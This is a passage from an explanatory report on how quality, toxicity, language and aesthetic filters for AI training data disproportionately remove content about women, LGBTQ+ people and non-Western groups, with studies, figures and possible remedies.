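The web page results also cover only people who are in Wikidata, where men and Westerners outnumber women and people from formerly colonised countries. They leave out private individuals and anyone a text identifies only as "she", "the nurse" or "a Nigerian student". The method may particularly favour the Wikipedia classifier, because the software recognised only people with Wikipedia pages, and text about them is probably more like Wikipedia than text about private individuals is.

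### Quality filters and harmful text

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that two quality filters increased the share of sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the flagged ones. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones, even though Wikipedia contains little abuse.

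This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on quality-filtered text produced more toxic replies. However, a flagged sentence is not necessarily harmful, and the tools disagree widely. The profanity-check tool flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged.

### The C4 word list

The word list in the first row of the table was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Google researchers later used it to clean C4, discarding every page that contained any word on the list. This is much harsher than removing single sentences, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did in their test, because one listed word can eliminate a long article.

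In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined 100,000 pages that the list had removed. They grouped the pages by vocabulary and found that only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

They also searched for 22 kinds of words that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. To compare them, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. For a word *w* and the event that a filter keeps a text, it is

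PMI = log [P(*w*, kept) / (P(*w*) P(kept))] = log [P(kept | *w*) / P(kept)].

The second form shows that PMI compares the retention rate of texts containing the word with the overall retention rate. It is zero if the rates are equal and negative if the filter keeps a smaller share of texts with that word than of texts overall. Dodge and colleagues used the same measure for removal and found that words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", were most strongly associated with being removed.

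The list removed a good deal of ordinary text about gay people along with the pornography and abuse it was meant to catch. When the researchers read a sample of the removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

The list also affected some groups of authors more than others. According to an automatic dialect classifier, it removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% in English associated with white speakers. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are uncertain, as in the later work on African American Language.

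A word list is easier to correct than a learned score. If a list removes a page about marriage law, developers can look up which word caused the removal and delete it from the list. A classifier combines many features into one score, so there may be no single feature that caused the removal. But a classifier, unlike a word list, can take the surrounding text into account.

### Matching images with captions

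Developers of image models need pictures with accurate descriptions. They usually collect the alternative text that websites provide for people who cannot see an image. Much of it is useless, because many website owners leave the field blank, enter a word like "text", or write for search engines. The standard filter is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and English texts. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, and the filter calculates their cosine similarity:

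cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The result is high when the two lists point in similar directions, which should mean that the text describes the image.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this filter on a 12.8-million-pair version of DataComp's CommonPool, a public collection of image–text pairs from the web. A threshold of 0.243 keeps the best-scoring 30%, as in the original DataComp work. The threshold that keeps 30% depends on the model, and for a smaller CLIP model it is 0.281.

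Language had a large effect on which captions passed the filter. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed. If 30% of all captions pass, only about 20% of those in other languages do, and the English share rises to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch and French captions passed more often than those in most non-Western languages. This is unsurprising for a model trained on English text, but the filter therefore removes many pictures because of the language of their captions. Websites from non-Western countries usually had lower pass rates too. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and non-Western sites was smaller and not always present.

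The researchers also searched the captions for the identity words that Dodge and colleagues used. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than those with the other identity words. This is the same pattern as with the C4 word list, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive content. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed at a high rate, 61%, partly because nearly all of them are in English.

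Hong and colleagues counted the people in the pictures by running Amazon's face recognition service on 100,000 images and keeping the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. As a check, they compared the same faces with photographs of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. The table shows the results of both methods. The pass rates in the first row are calculated from the published gaps.

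| Method | Male faces kept | Female faces kept | Female share before | Female share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service | about 29% | about 25% | 41.3% | 37.9% |
| Comparison with known faces | 27.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 41.8% |

In the first row, male faces outnumber female faces by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The filter removes a larger share of a group that is already underrepresented, which Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification".

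The effect of gender depends on age, which the overall figure for women does not show. Among people who looked younger than 20, girls were more common than boys and passed more often. Among older people, men were more common than women and passed more often, and older women had especially low pass rates.

Exclusion amplification describes the results for race less well. White faces made up 66.8% of the images, but they passed less often than Latino and Black faces. Asian faces had the lowest pass rate. Language may explain part of this if Asian faces appear more often with captions in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, but the face analysis did not separate the images by language. Among Black faces, the pass rate was 35% for men and 29% for women.

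Software guessed all these categories from people's appearance. The differences in pass rates do not prove that CLIP reacts to gender or race. If websites with many pictures of men have better captions, even an unbiased filter would keep more pictures of men.

The effect of word pairings in captions is harder to explain by caption quality alone. Captions with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men. Captions with "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often if they also mentioned men. A filter can therefore change how a corpus portrays women even if the number of women in it stays the same.

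Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, provide evidence that the regional losses affect model performance. They trained the same model on three sets of 5 billion image-text pairs: English pairs chosen by CLIP, pairs chosen by another classifier, and English pairs chosen at random. Training on the CLIP set gave the best results on standard Western tests, but both filtered sets gave worse results than the random set on tests with household objects and landmarks from around the world. The CLIP and random sets were both in English and the same size, so neither language nor the amount of data explains why the CLIP set did worse on these tests.

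### Images that people rate as attractive

Some developers also filter images by appearance. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor takes CLIP's list of numbers for an image and predicts how much people would like the picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on images selected this way. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines the predictor's effect on about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. About 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, scored 6.5 or higher, the threshold for the most selective version of the dataset.

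Captions mentioning women were more likely than average to reach that threshold, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of the selected captions, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. These counts also reflect how rare some of the words were before filtering. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the rate at which captions with a given word were kept to the average rate. The PMI for "Latino" and its variants was −0.95, which means the filter kept these captions at 39% of the average rate if the logarithm is natural.

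Among religious groups, captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were removed less often than those mentioning Jews and Muslims. Captions with "Asian" or "African" were removed less often than those with "European" or "Caucasian". Taylor and colleagues warn that this last comparison may be misleading, because people rarely mention in a caption that someone is white.

The gender result does not necessarily contradict the CLIP study, where female faces passed less often. The second study searched captions, and an image can show a woman without a caption that says so. Caption searches also match phrases like "men's shoes", so some of the images may not show people. The CLIP filter checks whether the caption fits the image, while the aesthetic score depends only on the image. The images in the second study had also already passed a CLIP filter.

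The ratings behind the predictor come from a narrow group. About 60% of its training images are from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% are AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87% of the ratings. The remaining 6% are logos rated by 18 people. The founder of LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, chose the model's design and data mix partly by his own taste. Taylor and colleagues connect this with the "male gaze", the tradition in Western art of portraying women for male viewers. The history makes that explanation plausible, but the audit did not test whether different raters would have produced a different gender balance.

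The researchers also scored 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and none of those came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Culture is only part of the reason, because the predictor also gives higher scores to realistic flat pictures, and many museum departments consist mostly of objects. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score, and 60 of the 177 images were of Japanese woodblock prints.

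A higher retention rate is not always good for the people in the pictures. Hong and colleagues found that captions with words for Latin American or Asian people passed the CLIP filter more often when they also mentioned women than when they mentioned men, and connected this with the sexualised portrayal of these women in the media. CLIP also kept about 25% of the image-text pairs from websites with adult or violent content, not much below the average of 30%. An image filter may therefore keep some pictures that the women in them would not have wanted in the data.

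## What happens to models trained on filtered data?

Filtering by quality score could make translation systems worse at feminine forms, but no published study seems to have tested this directly. The concern rests on a chain of five steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others:

1. A metric gives feminine wording a lower score. Researchers have measured this for many metrics and languages.
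2. A threshold then removes more feminine than masculine wording. Zaranis and colleagues demonstrated this on test sentences, where one threshold kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones.
3. The feminine share of a real corpus falls. This is likely if the filter treats the corpus like the test sentences, but nobody seems to have counted.
4. A system trained on that corpus writes feminine forms less often or less accurately. The evidence for this is indirect.
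5. People who need feminine forms spend more time and money on corrections. Researchers have measured this cost for Google Translate, whose errors have many possible causes.

Filtering can change a model's output less or more than it changes the data. A system that needs only a few hundred examples to learn the word *accademica* will still learn it if the filter removes a sixth of several thousand. But when a sentence is ambiguous and the system must choose one form, it usually writes the more probable one. If 52% of a word's examples are feminine, a filter with the retention rates above lowers that share to 48%, which could switch the system's default for the word from feminine to masculine.

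### The missing experiment

To test the effect on a model, researchers would train the same translation system three times: on a full corpus, on the part that a QE filter keeps, and on a random part of the same size. They would then compare the systems' gender gaps. If *G* is a system's accuracy on sentences about men minus its accuracy on sentences about women, then

effect of the selection = *G*(filtered) − *G*(random)

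effect of the smaller size = *G*(random) − *G*(full).

The result is hard to predict, because filtered systems also translate better overall. Training on cleaner pairs may make a system better at connecting "her" with "the librarian", which could outweigh the loss of feminine examples. A fourth system, trained on filtered data with the original share of feminine examples restored, would help separate the two effects.

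Peter and colleagues trained the first three systems in 2023. Only their English-to-German systems would be of much use for a gender test, since Chinese and Japanese have no grammatical gender. The gender benchmark MT-GenEval, released the year before, includes German, so the test would have taken little extra work, but they reported only general translation quality.

Later work has not filled the gap. Jang and colleagues name data filtering among the decisions that biased scores could distort, but they tested only the scores. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* concludes that with enough computation "the best data filter is no data filter", but this conclusion is about language models' general performance when data is scarce. If it holds, developers with enough computing power could keep the text that a filter removes without lowering average performance. Longpre and colleagues found that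 models gave more toxic replies after quality filtering, which suggests that filters can change a model's behaviour, but they did not report results for each group.

### Reranking with a biased metric

Zaranis and colleagues tested how QE metrics affect the output of an already trained system. They had TowerInstruct translate the gender-ambiguous sentences of MT-GenEval into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Russian. They first used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at every step. They then generated 50 candidates per sentence with some randomness and kept the one that a CometKiwi metric scored highest.

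The last column of the table shows gender balance as feminine matches minus masculine matches, apparently in percentage points. An output matches a gender if it contains the words found only in that gender's reference translation. The other columns give COMET-22 quality scores against each reference.

| Method | COMET, feminine reference | COMET, masculine reference | Feminine minus masculine matches |
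|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 86.73 | 88.45 | −45.67 |
| Best of 50, CometKiwi 22 | 87.66 | 89.39 | −46.84 |
| Best of 50, CometKiwi 23 XXL | 87.46 | 89.11 | −43.47 |

If every output matched one of the two references, 27.2% of the greedy translations would be feminine. The share would fall to 26.6% after reranking with CometKiwi 22 and rise to 28.3% after reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL. Both changes are small, and the published averages have no margins of error, so chance could explain at least the smaller one.

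CometKiwi 23 XXL made the output less masculine, which is surprising because it is the metric behind the threshold example. One likely reason is that greedy decoding is a poor baseline for this question. Suppose the system gives the feminine form of a word a probability of 20%. Greedy decoding never writes it, while random sampling writes it in about a fifth of the candidates. Selecting among those candidates with a gender-neutral metric would then yield some feminine translations, and even a metric that penalises feminine forms could yield more of them than greedy decoding. A fairer baseline would be a random choice among the 50 candidates, which the published comparison does not include.

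The candidates also limit a metric's effect. The sampling method discards any next token with a probability below 2%, so a feminine ending to which the system assigns a very low probability never appears among the candidates. Candidates also differ in other ways, so a better word elsewhere in the sentence can outweigh a small penalty for a feminine ending.

Reranking does not change the translation system. A corpus filter is applied earlier, to text that other people or programs wrote, and the system then learns from what remains. These results therefore cannot be used to predict the effect of filtering a corpus. They are more relevant to projects such as TranslateGemma, whose developers rerank translations and then train on the top-ranked ones, because the gender balance of those translations carries over into the training data.

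### Changing the gender mix of the training data

The best evidence that a corpus's gender mix affects a translation system comes from adding data. In *GFST*, the published version of their study of gender in training data, Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) began with ordinary systems that translate English into five languages. They again used pronouns to pick out clearly feminine and masculine sentences, this time from other English text, and had the systems translate them. A grammar program then discarded feminine sentences whose translations contained any masculine word, and masculine sentences whose translations contained any feminine word. The researchers added equal numbers of the remaining feminine and masculine sentences, paired with their translations, to the original corpus and trained new systems from scratch.

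They tested the systems on WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences about people in various occupations. In one, a salesperson sells books to a librarian "because it was her job", and only the word "her" shows that the salesperson is a woman. The table gives the percentage of translations in which a program judged the gender of the occupation to be correct. As a control, one set of systems received the same number of additional pairs, chosen at random.

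| Language | Original data | Random pairs added | Both genders added | Only feminine added | Only masculine added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5 | 78.7 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 75.5 |
| French | 66.2 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 69.3 | 64.8 |
| Hebrew | 47.5 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| Italian | 38.8 | 39.4 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| Russian | 34.1 | 33.3 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 34.8 |
| Average | 52.4 | 52.7 | 58.8 | 57.3 | 52.8 |

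Adding random pairs made almost no difference on average, so the improvement comes from the kind of sentence added. Feminine pairs alone produced most of it. In a check of 100 sentences per language, human readers confirmed the gains for German (from 79% to 93% correct) and Italian (50% to 65%), but not for Russian, where they judged about 80% correct both before and after. The scoring program had given the original Russian system only 34%, so its Russian scores are doubtful.

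Adding only masculine pairs most closely resembles what a biased filter would do, because both lower the feminine share. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between men and women widened in all five languages. The next table gives this gap in percentage points.

| Language | Original data | Only feminine added | Only masculine added |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 18.8 | −1.0 | 22.0 |
| French | 13.3 | 5.6 | 25.0 |
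| Hebrew | 30.9 | 25.1 | 34.7 |
| Italian | 50.9 | 24.6 | 65.0 |
| Russian | 46.6 | 43.0 | 50.9 |

Most of these changes to the data were far larger than any a filter is likely to cause. The original German corpus had roughly 36,000 clearly feminine sentences and 250,000 clearly masculine ones, and the researchers added 428,000 of a single gender. The French change was closer to a filter's likely effect because the corpus was so large. It had about 320,000 feminine and 1.1 million masculine sentences, so adding 150,000 masculine ones raised the ratio of masculine to feminine sentences by about 14%. A filter with the retention rates in the Italian threshold example would raise it by 19%. Yet the French gender gap nearly doubled, while adding random pairs raised it only to 15.0.

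This suggests that a shift as small as the one a filter causes could matter, but the comparison is loose. The added French sentences all contained a pronoun and consistently masculine wording, which probably makes them unusually effective training examples. A QE filter probably affects mostly feminine forms that the source does not require. The systems also date from 2021, and current translation models usually start from an LLM already trained on a great deal of text, so the parallel corpus may influence their use of gender less.

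General quality scores would not have shown any of this. The systems trained with both genders scored within 1 BLEU point of the originals in every language. In French, gender accuracy rose by 4.8 points while BLEU fell by 0.3.

### The same data, different gender accuracy

A system's architecture and training also affect how it handles gender. The two kinds of speech translation system in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* were trained on the same collection of recorded talks, in which masculine forms predominate. One kind chose the right gender form for about 80% of the words that women used about themselves, and the other for only 39 to 50%. Their training was not identical, because the better system had learned several target languages at once.

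The better system had evidently learned a general masculine default, which the recording could override, rather than simply memorising the more common form of each word. When the researchers replaced the information from the recording with zeros, leaving the system only the preceding words of the translation, it strongly favoured masculine forms.

If text translation works the same way, removing feminine examples may do the most harm in sentences that give no other clue to gender. There, a feminine form is correct only if the wider context calls for it. Tests with a pronoun in every sentence, such as WinoMT, could miss much of this harm.

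### Image models trained with and without filters

Developers of image models have run comparisons much closer to the missing experiment. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, trained with the same settings. One was trained on the full set of captioned images, the other on what remained after OpenAI removed sexual and violent images. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

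The filter reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so mentions of "woman" per mention of "man" fell by about 9%. OpenAI suggests that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. It later trained the filtered model further, giving more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had removed too often. On the examples where OpenAI had noticed a bias, the model's output became much more like the unfiltered model's, which supports the idea that the altered mix of images had caused the bias.

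OpenAI did not train a model on a random selection of the same size, but its filters removed only about 5% of the data, so the smaller size is unlikely to explain the difference. The bigger weaknesses are that OpenAI published no counts of the generated images and that its example prompt, "a ceo", may show a larger effect than the average prompt. The filters also targeted explicit content rather than quality.

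OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company later made its broad filters less strict, which reduced the bias against generating women. It gives no figures for the reduction. By default, DALL·E 3 produced a disproportionate number of people who looked white, female and young. A model can therefore overrepresent women even though its developers had to correct a filter that removed too many images of them.

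Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested a different filter, the common practice of keeping only images with English captions. They trained models that match images with text on English pairs only, on pairs in all languages, and on pairs in all languages with the captions translated into English. They trained each version three times to measure chance variation. These are some of the average accuracies, in percent:

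| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects worldwide (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western images | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

The English filter improves results on ImageNet, but it reduces accuracy elsewhere, most of all on images from poorer households. For homes with a monthly income of up to $200, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of the objects, compared with 62.4% for the richest group. Training on the translated data from all languages reduced this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points, but lowered accuracy for images from North America and Europe.

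The results also depend on how the models were tested. Adding data in other languages without translating it made almost no difference on the household objects test, probably because its labels are in English. But when Pouget and colleagues tested only the image half of the model on identifying the country in a photograph, given 25 examples per country, the untranslated data raised accuracy on one dataset from 23% to 37%. The model had learned much more about other countries than the test with English labels showed.

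Later training on worldwide data may repair much of the loss. A model trained on English data for the first two thirds of its training and on translated worldwide data for the last third reached 49.2% on landmarks, almost the same as a model trained only on worldwide data. When worldwide data made up only a sixth of the training, the score was 46.2%. Pouget and colleagues conclude that brief fine-tuning does not close the gap. These figures are consistent with that, though the longer second phase nearly closed it.

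Filtering by language is different from filtering by quality, however. Pouget and colleagues also applied a quality filter that removed about 60% of the pairs, and models trained on the worldwide data still did better on objects and landmarks than models trained on the English data. Both datasets had passed through the quality filter, so the comparison does not show that filter's effect. Wang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They found that models trained on English pairs chosen by CLIP did worse on such tests than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen ones.

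Wang and colleagues also show why a random control is necessary. They trained models on 100 billion pairs and on a random tenth of them, with the same total amount of training. With the smaller set, the error rate on ImageNet rose only from 24.9% to 25.6%, but the error rate for guessing where photographs of household objects were taken rose from 53.7% to 59.1%. Losing data at random can therefore hurt performance on rare content more than on common content. The amount of data made no difference to how strongly the models linked gender with occupation, which makes sense because a random tenth has nearly the same gender mix as the whole.

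### The cost of correcting translations

When a translation system writes the wrong gender, somebody has to notice and correct it. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured that work in *What the Harm?* with 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students, 88 participants in total (the abstract gives 90). Google Translate translated English sentences about people into Italian, Spanish and German. Following instructions, participants made the text refer to a woman or to a man, with only essential corrections. Different participants did the feminine and masculine versions of the task for each translation, so nobody saw the same one twice.

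Each row of the table covers 250 sentences. Time is in hours and minutes, and the edit rate is the number of changes per 100 words.

| Sentences and participants | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edit rate, feminine | Edit rate, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, speakers about themselves | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Italian, ambiguous | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
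| Spanish, ambiguous | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German, ambiguous | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, ambiguous, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.7 | 4.0 |

The masculine edit rate for German is a correction. The paper prints 5.47, but only 2.54 fits its own average and percentage difference.

On average, feminine versions took just over twice as long to edit as masculine ones and needed about three times as many edits. The figure in the paper's summary is four times as many edits, which is more than its averages support. Participants changed 221 of the 250 feminine translations but only 64 of the masculine ones. The gap was smallest when the English sentence stated the gender, but feminine versions still took 36% longer.

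The time ratio is probably too high for real work, because sentences that participants left unchanged count as taking no time, although a translator would still have to read them. The absolute difference of 79 minutes per 250 sentences, or about 19 seconds per sentence, is a better guide. It applies to text such as biographies and CVs, since every sentence in the test required a choice of gender.

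Whether the customer or the translator bears the cost depends on how the translator is paid. The researchers priced an average Italian set of 5,629 words at a full translation rate of €0.09 per word. Under one common scheme, the translator receives 35% of that rate if the edit rate is below 10 and 40% if it is between 10 and 20. The feminine version then costs the customer €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30. Most of this difference arises because the average feminine edit rate for these sets was 10.9, just above the price step at 10. Under a flat rate, both versions cost €177.30, and the translator is not paid for the extra work.

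Automatic scores are a poor substitute for measuring time and edits. The difference in BLEU between feminine and masculine translations correlated only weakly with the differences in those two measures. Reporting only BLEU in a retraining study could therefore give a wrong picture of how much a filter harms users.

The study measures the extra time spent correcting Google Translate's gender errors from all causes, and we don't know how much of that time is due to filtered training data. But its figures allow a rough estimate of how long any additional errors would take to correct. The feminine versions needed changes in 157 more sentences and took 79 minutes longer, or about 30 seconds per additional sentence. At that rate, if filtering caused a system to write the wrong gender in one more sentence out of every hundred about women, correcting 1,000 such sentences would take about five minutes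 longer.

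## Can a corpus be filtered without losing minority forms?

Developers could probably prevent much of the loss of gendered wording with few drawbacks, although nobody seems to have tested this by filtering a real parallel corpus. They can correct the scores, change how the filter uses them, or add the missing forms afterwards. Dialects and groups of authors are harder to protect, because developers often cannot tell which texts are written in a given dialect or by members of a given group.

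### Repairing the score

The most developed repair is FairQE, which Jang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. It combines an existing metric, such as CometKiwi, with an LLM in four steps:

1. The LLM looks for gender cues in the source and the translation, using a list of twelve types. Six are explicit, such as "she" or "Mrs", and six are ambiguous, such as "doctor" or "someone". If it finds none, the metric's score stands.
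2. The LLM writes feminine, masculine or neutral variants of the translation, changing only the gendered words.
3. The metric scores the original and all the variants. The LLM also grades the original, with instructions to ignore gender if the source leaves it open and to deduct points if the translation contradicts the source.
4. A formula blends the LLM's grade with the metric's score for the original.

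The weight of the LLM's grade depends on how strongly the metric reacts to gender. For ambiguous cues, *b*<sub>amb</sub> is the difference between the highest and lowest metric scores among the versions. For explicit cues, *b*<sub>exp</sub> is the amount by which a version with the wrong gender outscores the right one, or zero if it does not. Then

*B* = α·*b*<sub>amb</sub> + β·*b*<sub>exp</sub>

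*w* = *B* / (1 + *B*)

final score = *w*·*q*<sub>LLM</sub> + (1 − *w*)·*q*<sub>metric</sub>.

Jang and colleagues set both α and β to 5. Suppose a feminine translation of an ambiguous sentence scores 0.80, its masculine variant scores 0.82, and the LLM grades the translation at 0.90. Then *b*<sub>amb</sub> is 0.02, *B* is 0.10, *w* is about 0.09, and the final score is about 0.81.

With CometKiwi 22 as the metric, FairQE raised the average feminine-to-masculine score ratio across six languages from 0.9851 to 0.9936, closing more than half of the gap to parity. Among Hindi sentences with explicit gender, the share in which the correct form scored higher rose from 55% to 74%. Neutral wording gained much less. In Spanish, its score ratio to gendered wording rose from 0.9689 to 0.9693.

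The formula alone does not easily explain the smaller gap. If the masculine translation in the example went through the same steps and received the same LLM grade, its score would rise from 0.82 to 0.827, and the gap would shrink only from 0.020 to 0.018. FairQE may be raising the scores of feminine translations more often than those of masculine ones. Jang and colleagues describe one such case, a Spanish sentence about "adventurers". The LLM detected a gender cue next to the feminine *aventureras* but not next to the masculine *aventureros*, which Spanish also uses for mixed groups. The feminine score rose from 0.747 to 0.842, while the masculine one stayed at 0.761. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would keep the feminine version and discard an equally good masculine one.

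FairQE also agreed better with human ratings of English–German translations, with a combined measure of agreement rising from 0.743 to 0.812. Most of this gain probably comes from adding an LLM's judgement, since an LLM prompted to list translation errors reached 0.830 by itself. However, that LLM had a larger gender gap.

Cost is the main obstacle to filtering with FairQE. For 100 sentences, FairQE made 176 LLM calls and cost about 9.5 cents. At that rate, scoring the 292.8 million English–German pairs that Peter and colleagues started with would cost about $277,000. Developers could save most of this by repairing only the scores close to the threshold. Jang and colleagues intend FairQE for offline evaluation and did not test it as a filter.

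### One score for all variants

A simpler remedy is to give every acceptable gender variant of a translation the same score, such as the highest among them. If *la bibliotecaria* scores 0.69 and *el bibliotecario* 0.71, both count as 0.71 and pass a threshold of 0.70. This removes the gap for these pairs and requires only a rewritten variant and a second metric score, with no LLM grade. Averaging the scores instead would let a badly written variant lower the score of a good translation.

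The main objection to a shared score is that it works only when the variants are equally correct. If the source contains "her", a wrong masculine translation would get the same score as the right feminine one. Developers would therefore have to limit the rule to ambiguous sources, which they would first have to detect. In a German test set containing only ambiguous sentences, FairQE's detector labelled just 67% as ambiguous.

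### A lower threshold for one group

Developers can also set a separate threshold for each group, as TildeOpen's developers do for each language pair. In the earlier invented example, masculine translations score 0.87 on average and feminine ones 0.835. A common threshold of 0.80 keeps about 758 of every 1,000 masculine pairs and 637 of every 1,000 feminine pairs. Lowering the feminine threshold to 0.765 keeps about 758 of every 1,000 feminine pairs too.

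Whether this is a good idea depends on why the feminine scores are lower. The table compares two cases. In the first, the metric's bias causes the whole difference of 0.035. In the second, bias causes only 0.010 of it, and the rest comes from worse translations.

| Feminine threshold | Feminine pairs kept per 1,000 | If the whole gap is bias | If only 0.010 is bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 637 | 121 good pairs lost | 37 good pairs lost |
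| 0.790 | 674 | 84 good pairs lost | Correct |
| 0.765 | 758 | Correct | 84 weak pairs admitted |

In the second case, a threshold of 0.765 admits 84 pairs that would have failed if they had been masculine and of the same quality, so equal retention is the wrong target. Developers can estimate the bias by changing the gender in a sample of translations with ambiguous sources and comparing the scores before and after. They can then lower the threshold by only that difference.

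A single correction for all feminine text is crude because the bias varies from sentence to sentence. MetricX-25-QE scores feminine forms lower for plumbers but higher for nurses, so lowering the threshold for all feminine text would further favor the feminine forms for nurses. A shared score avoids this problem because it corrects each sentence separately.

### Quotas

A quota fixes each group's share of the final corpus. Costa-jussà, Li Lin and España-Bonet (2019) used one in *GeBioToolkit* to build a gender-balanced corpus from Wikipedia biographies in English, Spanish and Catalan. Their program inferred each person's gender from the most frequent gendered pronouns in the article. It found 53,389 sentences from biographies of men and 28,016 from biographies of women. To balance them, it discarded 47.5% of the sentences from men's biographies.

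The next step undid this balance by removing sentences whose length differed too much between languages, which left 16,679 sentences about men and 10,730 about women. If the steps ran in the order that Costa-jussà and colleagues describe, this check kept 60% of the sentences about men and 38% of those about women. The researchers then had to discard more sentences about men to get equal numbers, so a quota should come after the last filter.

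A strict quota discards good text. If 18% of a corpus's gendered sentences are feminine, reaching an even split by discarding masculine ones removes 64% of all gendered sentences. A milder quota preserves each group's original share by keeping the same fraction of each group, but like a lower threshold, it can admit weak text.

Developers can also apply quotas to kinds of text, which does not require them to identify people. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) describes grouping fine-tuning examples by similarity and picking the highest-scoring ones in each group. This improved most of the selection methods tested, one of them by more than 5% on Llama 3. But it helps a minority form only if that form gets its own group. If dialect posts about football are grouped with standard posts about football, they are still ranked against them.

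Even a filtering rule designed for demographic balance may restore only part of a minority group's lost share of the data. When developers remove near-duplicate images, they have to choose which copies to keep, and *FairDeDup* (2024) changes that choice to favour underrepresented groups. In a test on labelled images, people in the minority gender categories made up 32.92% of the full data, 31.91% after ordinary deduplication and 32.29% with the new rule. The new rule recovered a little over a third of the loss, and results on standard benchmarks were about the same.

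### Sampling instead of cutting

With a hard cut, a text just below the threshold has no chance of inclusion. Softer sampling gives every text some chance, which rises with its score. The developers of *QuRating* draw documents with probability

*p*(*d*) ∝ exp(*s* / τ),

where *s* is the document's rating in standard deviations and the "temperature" τ controls how much the rating matters. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes a hard cut, and at very high values it becomes random selection. At τ = 2, a document one standard deviation above average is 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as an average one.

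A small score gap has much less effect under sampling than under a hard cut. In the Italian example, where feminine scores are 0.342 standard deviations lower, a hard cut that keeps the top 10% of masculine pairs reduces the feminine share of a corpus from 30% to 18%. Sampling a similarly small fraction of the corpus at τ = 2 would select feminine pairs exp(−0.171), or 84%, as often as masculine ones, so the feminine share would fall only to about 26.5%.

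Sampling the training data instead of applying a hard cut did not lower the average task scores of QuRating's language models, as the table shows. The average with random selection was 44.9.

| Criterion | Hard cut | Sampling at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |

The models trained on sampled data were also much better at predicting ordinary text from the whole corpus. When documents were scored for educational value, perplexity (lower is better) was 10.6 after a hard cut and 8.9 after sampling. The hard-cut models scored higher on reading comprehension, 54.7 to 53.3. *DOSE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that handle both images and text. All of the scoring methods consistently beat random selection when used with weighted sampling, but none did with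 a hard cut.

The main objection to sampling is that it also lets in bad text. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a small sample drawn at τ = 2 averages half a standard deviation above the corpus mean, while the top 10% averages 1.75 standard deviations above it. In a parallel corpus, the lowest-scoring pairs may not be translations. Developers can remove the worst items before sampling. For example, the web corpus *CuraWeb* (2026) drops documents below a minimum quality score, then samples the rest by a weight that combines quality with diversity.

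### Restoring what the filter removed

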